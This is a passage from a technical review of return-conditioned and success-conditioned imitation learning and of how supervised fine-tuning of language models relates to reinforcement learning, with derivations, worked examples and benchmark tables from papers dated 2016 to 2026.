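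These theorems help to explain why the method worked on simulated robots, where there is little randomness. But success in them means how often the policy reaches the requested goal. In the almost deterministic example where one action always gives a reward of 0.99, a policy with a target of 1 maximises its chance of getting 1, but that chance is only 1% and the policy's average return is very poor.

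### Repairs that bring back value estimates

Recent fixes have focused on choosing better targets and making the policy respond to them. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses stitching by dropping the rule that the target must fall with each reward. Instead, at every step, the policy receives the highest return that any recorded run earned from the current state. A network can learn this target by quantile regression, for example by estimating the return that only 1% of runs from that state exceed. The method therefore needs two supervised fits and no dynamic programming.

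In the York and Leeds example, the target is 0 in York and 1 in Leeds, so an agent that reaches Leeds takes the correct turning. But both first moves from York have the same best recorded return, 0, so the agent goes to Leeds only half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that a version of the target that considers more steps can find the best policy the data support. The right quantile also depends on the data. In a simulated maze, a quantile of 0.95 was high enough when 10% of the runs reached the goal, but the method needed 0.99 when 1% did.

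Liu and colleagues also present a theorem that their policy is at least as good as any that follows the subtraction rule. The two-action example shows that this can't hold when outcomes are random. The highest recorded return is 1, so their policy chooses the risky action and gets 0.4 on average, whereas always requesting a return of 0.7 gets 0.7. Taking the best outcome at every state strengthens the bias toward lucky results. The method keeps nearly all the simplicity of supervised learning because it solves only the problem that arises when outcomes are deterministic.

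On D4RL's nine robot datasets, choosing targets this way helped the small network considerably and the Decision Transformer slightly. Liu and colleagues got the larger gain by adding learned action values, using part of QT, a 2024 method that trains a transformer to imitate the data and choose actions with high estimated values.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small network, best of three fixed targets | 58.2 |
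| Small network, highest recorded return | 66.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return | 76.5 |
| Highest recorded return with learned action values | 85.0 |
| QT | 89.8 |

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, start from a different complaint, that Decision Transformers often ignore the target. On one simulated robot, changing the requested return had almost no effect on the return obtained. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a network $Q$ that estimates action values, and tries to ensure that a higher target never leads to an action with a lower estimated value:

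$$Q\big(s, \pi(s, R + \delta)\big) \ \ge\ Q\big(s, \pi(s, R)\big) \quad \text{for } \delta > 0.$$

During training, one method changes the target return by a random amount and compares the estimated values of the two resulting actions. If the higher target produces the lower-valued action, the policy incurs a penalty equal to the difference in value. Otherwise only the imitation loss applies. This limits the policy's reliance on the value estimates, which can be badly wrong for actions missing from the data.

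Yang and Zhang train $Q$ on each reward plus the estimated value of the action that the policy would take next if the target were somewhat higher. The estimates therefore reflect better behaviour than the average run in the data. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the target increases. In the two-action example, with accurate values, an extremely high target would thus lead the policy to choose the safe action, whereas ordinary return conditioning has no data for such a target. They report competitive returns on D4RL and a closer match between requested and obtained returns. They could also make a robot run at different speeds with the same policy by changing only the target.

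This approach loses much more of the simplicity of supervised learning. The policy still imitates recorded actions and takes a target as input, but its training now depends on value estimates that are updated from other value estimates. Chen and colleagues had proposed sequence modelling partly to avoid this procedure.

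## What imitating successes optimises, 2022 to 2026

People continued to imitate successes despite the counterexamples. Developers fine-tune language models on the models' own correct answers, and roboticists train on the runs that an automatic detector marks as successful. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this practice success conditioning. Since it need not find the best policy, the question is what problem it does solve. Russo proves that imitating past successes can't make a policy worse, which seems at first to contradict a 2022 paper's proof that it can.

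### Averaging before improving

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, study agents that pursue several goals and imitate their own relabelled runs, as in the method of Ghosh and colleagues. Let $\beta(a \mid s, e)$ be the policy that collected the data while pursuing goal $e$, and let $p(e \mid s)$ be how often the agent was pursuing $e$ when it was in state $s$. With unlimited data and an exact fit, one round of training is equivalent to two steps:

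$$\bar\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_e p(e \mid s)\, \beta(a \mid s, e), \qquad \pi(a \mid s, e) \ \propto\ \bar\beta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\bar\beta}(s, a, e).$$

Here $Q^{\bar\beta}(s,a,e)$ is the discounted probability of reaching $e$ after taking action $a$ and then following the averaged policy $\bar\beta$. The right-hand step is the update of reward-weighted regression, which never lowers the return. But the update starts from $\bar\beta$, because the new label replaces the goal the agent was pursuing when it chose the action.

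Averaging does harm when goals require different actions in the same state. In the two-goal example of Štrupl and colleagues, one round of training reduced the best policy's success rate from 60% to 52% for this reason. Averaging does no harm if the goals call for similar actions, and it has no effect if the agent visits different states for different goals.

The harm can be greater if the agent pursues some goals more often than others. Suppose that in the same example, where each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time, the agent receives the first goal nine times as often as the second. Starting from a random policy, its success rate on the second goal is 52% after one round, 49% after three and 42% after ten. The rate approaches 40%, below the 50% from choosing at random, because the policy ends up taking the first goal's action whichever goal it receives. Eysenbach and colleagues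 found the same kind of failure in a small navigation problem, also with a nine-to-one ratio. The policy trained by repeated relabelling learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one.

Their remedy is to fit a second policy, $\pi_N(a \mid s)$, by plain imitation of the same data without any goals. This policy estimates $\bar\beta$, so dividing by it removes the average and leaves something proportional to $Q$. The new policy is then

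$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, e) \ \propto\ \beta(a \mid s, e)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s, e)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}.$$

In the two-goal example, this multiplies the odds of the right action by 1.5 per round, no matter how often the agent receives each goal. After ten rounds from a random start, the success rate is 59.7% for both goals.

Longer runs need another correction, because $Q^{\bar\beta}$ assumes that the agent will follow the averaged policy after its first action. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues reuse a run collected for one goal as an example for another only if its probabilities under the two goals' policies differ by a factor within $\epsilon$ of 1. The return, on a scale from 0 to 1, then eventually falls short of the best possible by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing a return within 0.1 of the best requires an $\epsilon$ of about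 0.000005, which would rule out nearly all sharing between goals. They left this filter out of their main experiments, so the proof doesn't cover the version tested there.

That version improved on ordinary relabelling by a median of only 3% on the benchmark tasks of Ghosh and colleagues. The median improvement was 149% when the data contained mostly poor actions and 62% when the goals came from a skewed distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the original benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform.

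If the agent pursues only one goal while collecting data, relabelling does not average across goals. Repeated relabelling is then reward-weighted regression, which reaches the best policy for that goal if the updates are exact.

### The problem that success conditioning solves

Russo analyses this simpler case. A single behaviour policy $\pi_0$ produces runs that end in success or failure, and the new policy $\pi_+$ imitates the actions in the successful ones. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ the average of $Q$ over the behaviour policy's actions, and $A = Q - V$ the advantage. Bayes' rule gives

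$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right),$$

which is the multiplicative update from the 2021 convergence proof for reward-weighted regression. Russo's contribution is to identify the optimisation problem that one such update solves.

The solution uses a measure of difference called the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1\right)^2.$$

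For the success-conditioned policy, the term in brackets is $A/V$. Its square, averaged over the behaviour policy's actions, is $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/V^2$. Russo calls this quantity the action-influence, $\mathcal{I}(s)$. It measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success, relative to the average chance.

The improvement turns out to be the same number. As with reward-weighted regression, the average advantage of the new policy's actions is $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/V$. Dividing by $V$ gives the identity

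$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)}{V(s)} = \chi^2\big(\pi_+(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\big) = \mathcal{I}(s).$$

The relative advantage, the change in the policy and the action-influence are equal at every state. All three are 0.074 in the two-action example if we read the average payoffs of 0.7 and 0.4 as success probabilities.

Russo illustrates the identity with two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy chooses each half the time and succeeds half the time. Of its successes, 49.5% come from the worse action and 50.5% from the better one, so the new policy chooses them with those probabilities. Its success rate is $0.495^2 + 0.505^2 = 0.50005$. The improvement of 0.00005 is 0.01% of 0.5, which equals the action-influence of 0.0001. Always choosing the better action would succeed 50.5% of the time, so one round closes only 1% of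 the gap.

The same difference of one percentage point matters much more on a hard task. If the actions succeed 0.5% and 1.5% of the time, the action-influence is 0.25, and one round raises the success rate from 1% to 1.25%.

To see which optimisation problem this solves, take a single state and any policy $\pi$. Its average advantage is $\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a) - 1)\,A(a)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

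$$\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\ \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Q)},$$

and reaches that limit only if $\pi/\pi_0 - 1$ is a non-negative multiple of the advantage. Success conditioning has exactly this form, so no policy that changes as little can have a higher average advantage.

For problems with many states, Russo's theorem says that $\pi_+$ maximises the average advantage over the states that the behaviour policy visits, subject to

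$$\sum_s d^+(s)\, \chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\big) \ \le\ \sum_s d^+(s)\, \mathcal{I}(s),$$

where $d^+(s)$ is the average number of visits to $s$ in a successful run. This is a trust-region problem, which means maximising an estimate of improvement within a limited distance of the current policy. The estimate ignores the fact that a new policy visits different states, but the actual success probability also improves: from every state, it rises by at least a fraction $\mathcal{I}(s)$ of its old value.

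The limit in this problem equals the distance that success conditioning happens to move, rather than a value someone chooses. The theorem therefore shows that the update goes in the best direction for its size, but not that this size is sensible. In the example with 0.495 and 0.505, the update is far too small.

### How far the policy can move

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the method that PPO approximates, limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, which is infinite if the new policy drops an action. The chi-squared divergence stays finite in this case. For example, it is 1 when a policy goes from two equally likely actions to only one of them. But it heavily penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare action. If the limit is 0.1 and the behaviour policy takes an action once in 10,000 times, the chi-squared limit lets that action's probability rise to about 0.3%, whereas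 the same limit on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ lets it rise to about 2.3%.

The update formula also limits each round to multiplying an action's probability by at most $1/V$, since $Q$ is at most 1. If a policy already succeeds half the time, one round can at most double the probability of any action, even an action that always succeeds.

Russo suggests using the identity to predict improvement before deploying the new policy. One can compute the chi-squared divergence from the two policies' action probabilities in states from successful runs, without collecting or labelling new runs. This works for exact success conditioning, but a fitted network can also move away from the behaviour policy by overfitting, and that movement would not indicate improvement. How well the measure works in large-scale training is an open question.

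Russo does bound the effect of fitting errors on the success rate. If the fitted policy $\hat\pi$ has a supervised loss that exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$ per successful run, then

$$|\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_+)| \ \le\ \sqrt{M\Delta/2},$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of success. $M$ measures how much more often $\pi_+$ visits any state than the successful runs did. The two can differ because successful runs were partly lucky, and imitating their actions does not reproduce the luck. When transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, $M = 1$, so an excess loss of 0.0002 changes the success rate by at most one percentage point. This is much less demanding than the bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, partly because it measures the loss only on successful runs, of which there may be few.

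### Why the two results are compatible

The two-goal example satisfies both theorems. If the agent pursues the goals equally often, the average of its two best policies would reach either goal 50% of the time. The 52% success rate after relabelling is higher than this, as Russo guarantees, but lower than the original 60%, as in the negative result of Eysenbach and colleagues. Russo's identity also holds, since the action-influence is $(0.1/0.5)^2 = 0.04$ and 52% is 4% higher than 50%.

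The theorems therefore compare the new policy with different baselines. Russo uses the policy that describes all the data, while Eysenbach and colleagues use the policy the agent was following for that goal. Their paper also contains a version of Russo's guarantee that the new policy does at least as well as the average policy, but they call this an apples-to-oranges comparison.

Russo's guarantee could apply to each goal if the state included the requested goal and a run counted as successful only when it reached that goal. This would avoid averaging, but the agent would have to discard every run that reached the other goal, which is half of all runs under a random policy. Relabelling keeps those runs as examples, but it mixes up the reasons for the actions in them.

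When data come from several people or several versions of a model, Russo's theorem requires the state to include enough history to account for differences between them. Otherwise an action may look successful mainly because experts tend to take it.

### Thresholds as substitutes for return

Success conditioning needs a yes-or-no outcome, but many tasks have graded rewards. If returns lie between 0 and 1, one can label each run a success with probability equal to its return, much as Toussaint and colleagues did with rewards. Russo's guarantee then applies to the original objective. (Weighting each run by its return has the same effect on average, without the added noise.)

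In practice, people more often choose a threshold and imitate the runs that reach it. This replaces the original objective with the probability of reaching the threshold. Russo gives an exact formula for the effect at each state. If tildes mark quantities computed with the threshold, then

$$\frac{\text{gain in return with the threshold}}{\text{gain in return with faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}}{\mathcal{I}}}\ \times\ \mathrm{Corr}(A, \tilde A).$$

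Here "gain" means the average true advantage of the new policy's actions. A threshold can increase the gain by separating the actions more sharply, but it can also reduce the correlation between the two sets of advantages or make it negative. The two-action example shows both effects.

| A run counts as a success | Safe succeeds | Gamble succeeds | Action-influence | New probability of safe | Return |
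|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with probability equal to its payoff | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.636 | 0.591 |
| if it pays at least 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.714 | 0.614 |
| if it pays 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.400 |

A threshold of 0.7 ranks the actions correctly and exaggerates the difference between them, so it improves the return more than the faithful labels do. With a threshold of 1, the correlation is $-1$ and the return falls from 0.55 to 0.4. The large action-influence in the last row shows that policy change can be a misleading measure of progress. The chance of a payoff of 1 doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, so the identity holds for the substitute objective while the true objective gets worse.

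Russo gives a larger example with 100 actions. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but usually give close to 0 or close to 1. Moderately high thresholds work much better than faithful labels. At a threshold of 0.8, for instance, the reliable action passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. At 0.99, those figures fall to about 1.5% and 6%, so conditioning favours the volatile actions.

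Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, had found the same problem in a search method that repeatedly keeps a fixed percentage of the best-scoring candidates. When scores are noisy, this method optimises a quantile of the score instead of its average. In the two-action example, selecting the best 20% of runs keeps only winning gambles, because the best fifth of the gamble's outcomes all score 1. Goschin and colleagues restored the original objective with a variant they call proportional.

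A strict threshold for success also leaves less data to imitate. In a small experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, an agent learned to move far to the left or right along a line. Counting only the outermost positions as successes gave worse policies than a looser threshold with few runs, but better ones with many.

### Repeating the update

Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning reaches the best policy. In October 2026, Brun and Sun proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that it reaches the best policy among those that use only actions the first policy sometimes takes. They assume finitely many states and actions, exact updates, and a positive expected return from every state under the first policy. Individual rewards can be zero, which the 2021 proof did not allow.

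The argument resembles the 2021 one. The values again rise towards limits. If an available action's value $Q$ still exceeded its state's value $V$ in the limit, repeatedly multiplying the action's probability by $Q/V$ would eventually push that probability above 1.

The 2021 proof showed that the error eventually shrinks geometrically, but not how many rounds pass before this begins. Brun and Sun give explicit numbers. For problems with one step and rewards between 0 and 1, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after at most

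$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\log E}\, \log\frac{1-D}{D\varepsilon},\ \ \frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

rounds, where $D$ is the first policy's probability of choosing a best action and $E$ is the ratio of the best reward to the second-best. The right-hand term is useful when two actions are nearly equal and $\log E$ is close to zero.

In the two-action example with faithful labels, the formula guarantees a return within 0.001 of the best after 13 rounds, though it actually takes 11. For the success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, the formula guarantees this after 346 rounds, though it actually takes 110. Comparing the two average rewards would identify the better action immediately.

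For problems with many steps and a discount factor below 1, the bound is proportional to $(1/\varepsilon)^p$, and $p$ can be large. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best action in every state is initially worth at least 0.5. In the version with explicit constants, $p$ is then about 98, so getting within 0.1 of the best return could take more than $10^{98}$ rounds. Value iteration, a standard planning method for known environments, needs a number of rounds proportional to only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The bound is for the worst case, and Brun and Sun say typical problems may converge much faster, but the theorem does not explain why a few rounds are often enough in practice.

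The restriction to actions already tried matters even for a language model, which normally gives every token some probability. If the best action starts at a probability of one in a million, a learner that works from samples would need about a million of them to see that action once, and it can't imitate the action until it does. Exact rounds avoid this problem because they include every possible action. In the formula for one-step problems, a small starting probability adds only a logarithmic term to the number of exact rounds. If the same action is 1.75 times as good as the next best, 38 rounds suffice for an error of 0.001.

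### Larger steps from the same data

A learner can also take a larger step without collecting new data. Since $\pi_+/\pi_0$ equals $Q/V$, two supervised fits, one to the successful runs and one to all runs, are enough to construct the policy

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \ \propto\ \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right)^{w} \ \propto\ \pi_0(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)^w.$$

Setting $w = 1$ gives ordinary success conditioning. In a one-step problem, $w = 5$ gives the same policy as five exact rounds, which in the two-action example chooses the safe action with probability 0.943. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) shows that a technique from image generation can sample from such policies, which lets a user adjust $w$ after training. In longer problems, a large $w$ is not equivalent to repeated rounds, because $Q$ is still defined with the old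 policy making the later decisions. Raising the ratio to a power also magnifies any error in the two fits.

This requires a success label whose probability increases with the quality of the action. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, show what goes wrong if the policy is instead conditioned on a particular advantage $y$. If the labels are the true advantages plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the exponent produces weights of

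$$\exp\left(-\frac{w\,(y - A(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

These weights favour actions whose advantage is close to $y$ and penalise those with a higher advantage as well as those with a lower one. Increasing $w$ makes the policy match the request more closely, even when better actions are available.

They solve this by comparing a high request $y_+$ with a low one $y_-$. The squared advantages cancel in the ratio $\pi(a \mid s, y_+)/\pi(a \mid s, y_-)$, which leaves a weight proportional to $\exp\big((y_+ - y_-)\,A(s,a)/\sigma^2\big)$, so a better action now always gets a larger weight. Multiplying $\pi_0$ by this ratio, raised to the power $w$, gives the exponential weights of relative entropy policy search, with a temperature of $\sigma^2/(w(y_+ - y_-))$.

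The calculation assumes that the policy responds to the request, but Zhou and Levine found that ordinary advantage-conditioned policies often don't. Across 20 simulated tasks, changing the request from a low advantage to a high one altered the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise used to generate them. They got a stronger response by training a network to learn only the difference between the conditional policy and plain imitation. They also trained it on extra actions sampled from the imitation policy and labelled with estimated advantages. This method outperformed earlier offline methods on 26 long tasks with sparse rewards. Its policy learns from a supervised loss, but a separately trained value function supplies the advantages, including those for actions that nobody tried in the recorded state.

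## Likelihood and expected reward in language-model training, 2016 to 2026

A translation that differs from the reference by one word is usually almost as good, but maximum likelihood gives a model no more credit for it than for gibberish. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues addressed this in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) by changing the training targets. They replaced the single reference $y^*$ with a distribution over outputs,

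$$q(y \mid y^*) \ \propto\ e^{r(y,\,y^*)/\tau},$$

where $r$ scores how close $y$ is to the reference and $\tau$ is a temperature. The model then learns by ordinary maximum likelihood from samples of $q$. If three candidate translations score 1, 0.8 and 0, a temperature of 0.2 gives them probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. As the temperature falls to zero, only the reference is left.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has the same target distribution, $q$, but minimises reverse KL, while this method minimises forward KL. This method therefore requires sampling from $q$ but not from the model. Sampling from $q$ is easy when the score counts the edits between two sentences, but the method does not help when the hard part is finding even one output with a high reward, as in a difficult mathematics problem.

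### Supervised fine-tuning written as a policy gradient

Supervised fine-tuning usually has one demonstration $y^*$ per prompt and no partial credit. Under a match reward, the average policy gradient is the supervised gradient multiplied by the model's probability of producing $y^*$, so dividing the reward by that probability recovers the supervised gradient exactly:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

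The symbol $\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the output matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, read this as a policy gradient with a badly designed reward, which is almost always zero but very large when the output matches a demonstration to which the model assigned low probability. They argue that dividing by $p_\theta$ is why training is unstable and why fine-tuned models tend to generalise worse than models trained with rewards. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes supervised fine-tuning as a degenerate kind of reinforcement learning with high variance.

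The expected value of this reward is $p_\theta(y^* \mid x) \times 1/p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = 1$ for every policy, so the algebra, though correct, doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning maximises it. The identity holds only if the learner treats the reward as a constant during each update, as with the calibration reward of Gan and colleagues.

The high variance is also hypothetical, because it would affect a learner that sampled from the model and waited for a match. A supervised learner reads the answer, so its update for a given example has no sampling noise. The large reward doesn't imply a large average update either. If the model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.001, the reward is 1,000, but only one sample in a thousand receives it. A language model turns a score for each token into probabilities, and the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the right token's score is $1 - p$,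 which never exceeds 1. This slope is 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001 and 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5. Under the match reward, the slopes are about 0.001 and 0.25. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore gives unlikely tokens much more weight than the match reward does, and it is reasonable to ask whether it should.

The identity also does not change where the data comes from. The model trains on demonstrations written by others, so it can learn from one it would never have produced itself, but it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

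The connection is closer when the model writes its own training data. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) considers a model that produces $N$ plans, of which a checker accepts $N_+$. The policy gradient estimated from all the plans is then

$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta J} = -\frac{N_+}{N}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the average supervised loss on the accepted plans. If the checker accepts 100 of 1,000 plans, one supervised step equals one policy-gradient step with ten times the step size. Further training on the same plans needs importance weights to remain a policy gradient.

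### A lower bound on expected reward

People normally train on filtered data for many steps. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this can still help, using a bound from the literature on reward-weighted regression. Unlike the bound in the EM argument, this one applies to expected reward rather than its logarithm.

Suppose a policy $\mu$ produced the data before filtering. The expected reward of another policy is an average over $\mu$'s outputs with importance weights:

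$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, R(y)\right].$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \ \ge\ J(\mu) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(y) \log \frac{p_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right].$$

If the reward is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for the rest, only the correct outputs contribute to the average. The only part that depends on $\theta$ is then their log-likelihood, so fine-tuning on the filtered data raises the bound. (Papers sometimes print this inequality without its constant terms. It is then true but empty, since a log-likelihood is never positive and an expected reward is never negative.)

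The bound is exact at $\theta = \mu$ and gets looser as the ratio moves away from 1. In the two-action example, with the average payoffs of 0.7 and 0.4 treated as probabilities of success, the bound behaves as follows.

| Probability of safe | Lower bound | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0.636 | 0.571 | 0.591 |
| 0.9 | 0.434 | 0.670 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0.700 |

At 0.5 the bound and the expected reward also have the same slope. Fine-tuning stops at 0.636, where the bound is highest, although the expected reward is still rising. Qin and Springenberg give a similar example with two levers. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 1 half the time. If the data contain equal numbers of pulls of each lever, the filtered data contain twice as many pulls of the better one. The fine-tuned policy then has an expected reward of 5/6, whereas always pulling the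 better lever would give 1.

To fix this, Qin and Springenberg apply the inequality to $p_\theta/q$, where $q$ is a recent copy of the model, so each correct example gets a weight of $q(y)/\mu(y)$. In the two-action example, every refit with an updated copy multiplies the odds of playing safe by 1.75, just as a fresh dataset would, so the policy approaches the best one using only the original data. This works because the learner knows from $\mu$ how often each action was tried, and can use the number of successes to work out how many failures the filter discarded. The weights become very uneven as the model moves away from $\mu$, so Qin and Springenberg limit their size.

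They tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter model with 1,000 worked solutions written by Google's Gemini Flash. They could not compute the probabilities that Gemini had given to those solutions, so they used their own starting model in place of $\mu$. The weights then measure how much more likely each solution has become since training began, and do not account for discarded failures. The trained model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of three problems out of 30. The gain was 3.5 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 0.4 on an easier mathematics test. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), whose method limits how far each update can move the model, reports better final results than this weighting.

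### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues chose another remedy, which is to multiply the loss by the probability that their identity divides by. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, starts from the loss

$$-\,\mathrm{sg}\big(p_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big)\, \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the learner treats the probability as a constant when it computes the gradient. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, each update increases the probability of matching the demonstration instead of the logarithm of that probability. This is the match reward, with the average gradient computed exactly by reading the answer. It also has the match reward's optimum, which is always to give the most common answer.

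This version is impractical for long responses. A model that gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9 gives the whole response a probability of about 0.00003, so it would learn almost nothing from it. Wu and colleagues therefore weight each token separately:

$$-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)\, \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

The gradient now increases the sum of the token probabilities, whereas the probability of a whole response is their product. In effect, the model receives a reward of one for each token it predicts correctly given the correct preceding tokens. This can lead to a different policy. Suppose the demonstrations for a prompt are "Los Angeles" 40% of the time and "New York", "New Orleans" and "New Delhi" 20% of the time each. The sequence version learns to output "Los Angeles", which matches 40% of the demonstrations. The token version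 learns to begin with "New", because 60% of the demonstrations do, but whichever of the three names it completes matches only 20%.

For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
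| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |

Dynamic Fine-Tuning changes one line of code and produces large gains. On a set of olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 15.88% to 12.63%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.08%. But the tests sampled answers from each model's unmodified probabilities. A match reward concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, which reduces random slips in a long calculation. The scores don't separate this effect from any improvement in mathematical ability.

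In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the method can also do harm. They trained one model on medical exam questions and another on mathematics. Their own method adds a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Training | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 examples | Mathematics, 10,000 examples | Mathematics, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
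| None | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| Ordinary | 33.37 | 35.71 | 16.73 | 19.15 |
| Dynamic | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.77 | 26.04 |
| Dynamic with penalty | 42.03 | 39.98 | 28.75 | 30.50 |

Dynamic Fine-Tuning on 10,000 medical examples left the model worse than before training. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which demonstrations that already have high probability under the model get more weight, which raises their probability further. Training then concentrates on a shrinking part of the data while the model drifts away from its starting point. Penalizing this drift improved the results, but adding the same kind of penalty to ordinary fine-tuning did not help in medicine, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement.

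The weights seem better suited to teaching a model to use what it has already learned than to teaching it new facts. A mathematics solution consists largely of steps to which a mathematics model already assigns reasonable probability, whereas a medical model assigns low probability to an unfamiliar fact. The experiment can't settle this, because it used different models for mathematics and medicine.

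*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights examples in nearly the opposite way. The method samples two answers to each prompt, estimates the pass rate, and multiplies the supervised loss on the demonstration by 1 minus that estimate. A prompt the model always solves gets no weight. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 56.4% to 52.2%, while the weighted version raised it to 57.4%. GRPO, the policy-gradient method that compares attempts within a group, reached 59.4%.

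The two kinds of weight can differ for the same prompt because a model may reliably solve a problem by its own method and still assign a very low probability to the demonstrated solution. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation is not an identity. They start with a policy gradient, replace the model's own correct answers with the demonstration, and keep the model's pass rate in one place while setting it to 1 in another.

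### Expected reward as the first term of log-likelihood

The same comparison can start from reinforcement learning. Let $p$ be the pass rate on a prompt, the total probability of all correct answers. Expected reward averages $p$ over prompts, and a likelihood objective averages $\log p$. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, relate the two with the standard series for the logarithm:

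$$\log p = \log\big(1 - (1-p)\big) = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The quantity $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. One minus this is called pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, which is the gradient of the pass rate. This approximation is good when $p$ is close to 1 and poor when $p$ is small.

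Keeping the first $T$ terms gives a gradient of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} (1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla_\theta p = \frac{1 - (1-p)^T}{p}\, \nabla_\theta p.$$

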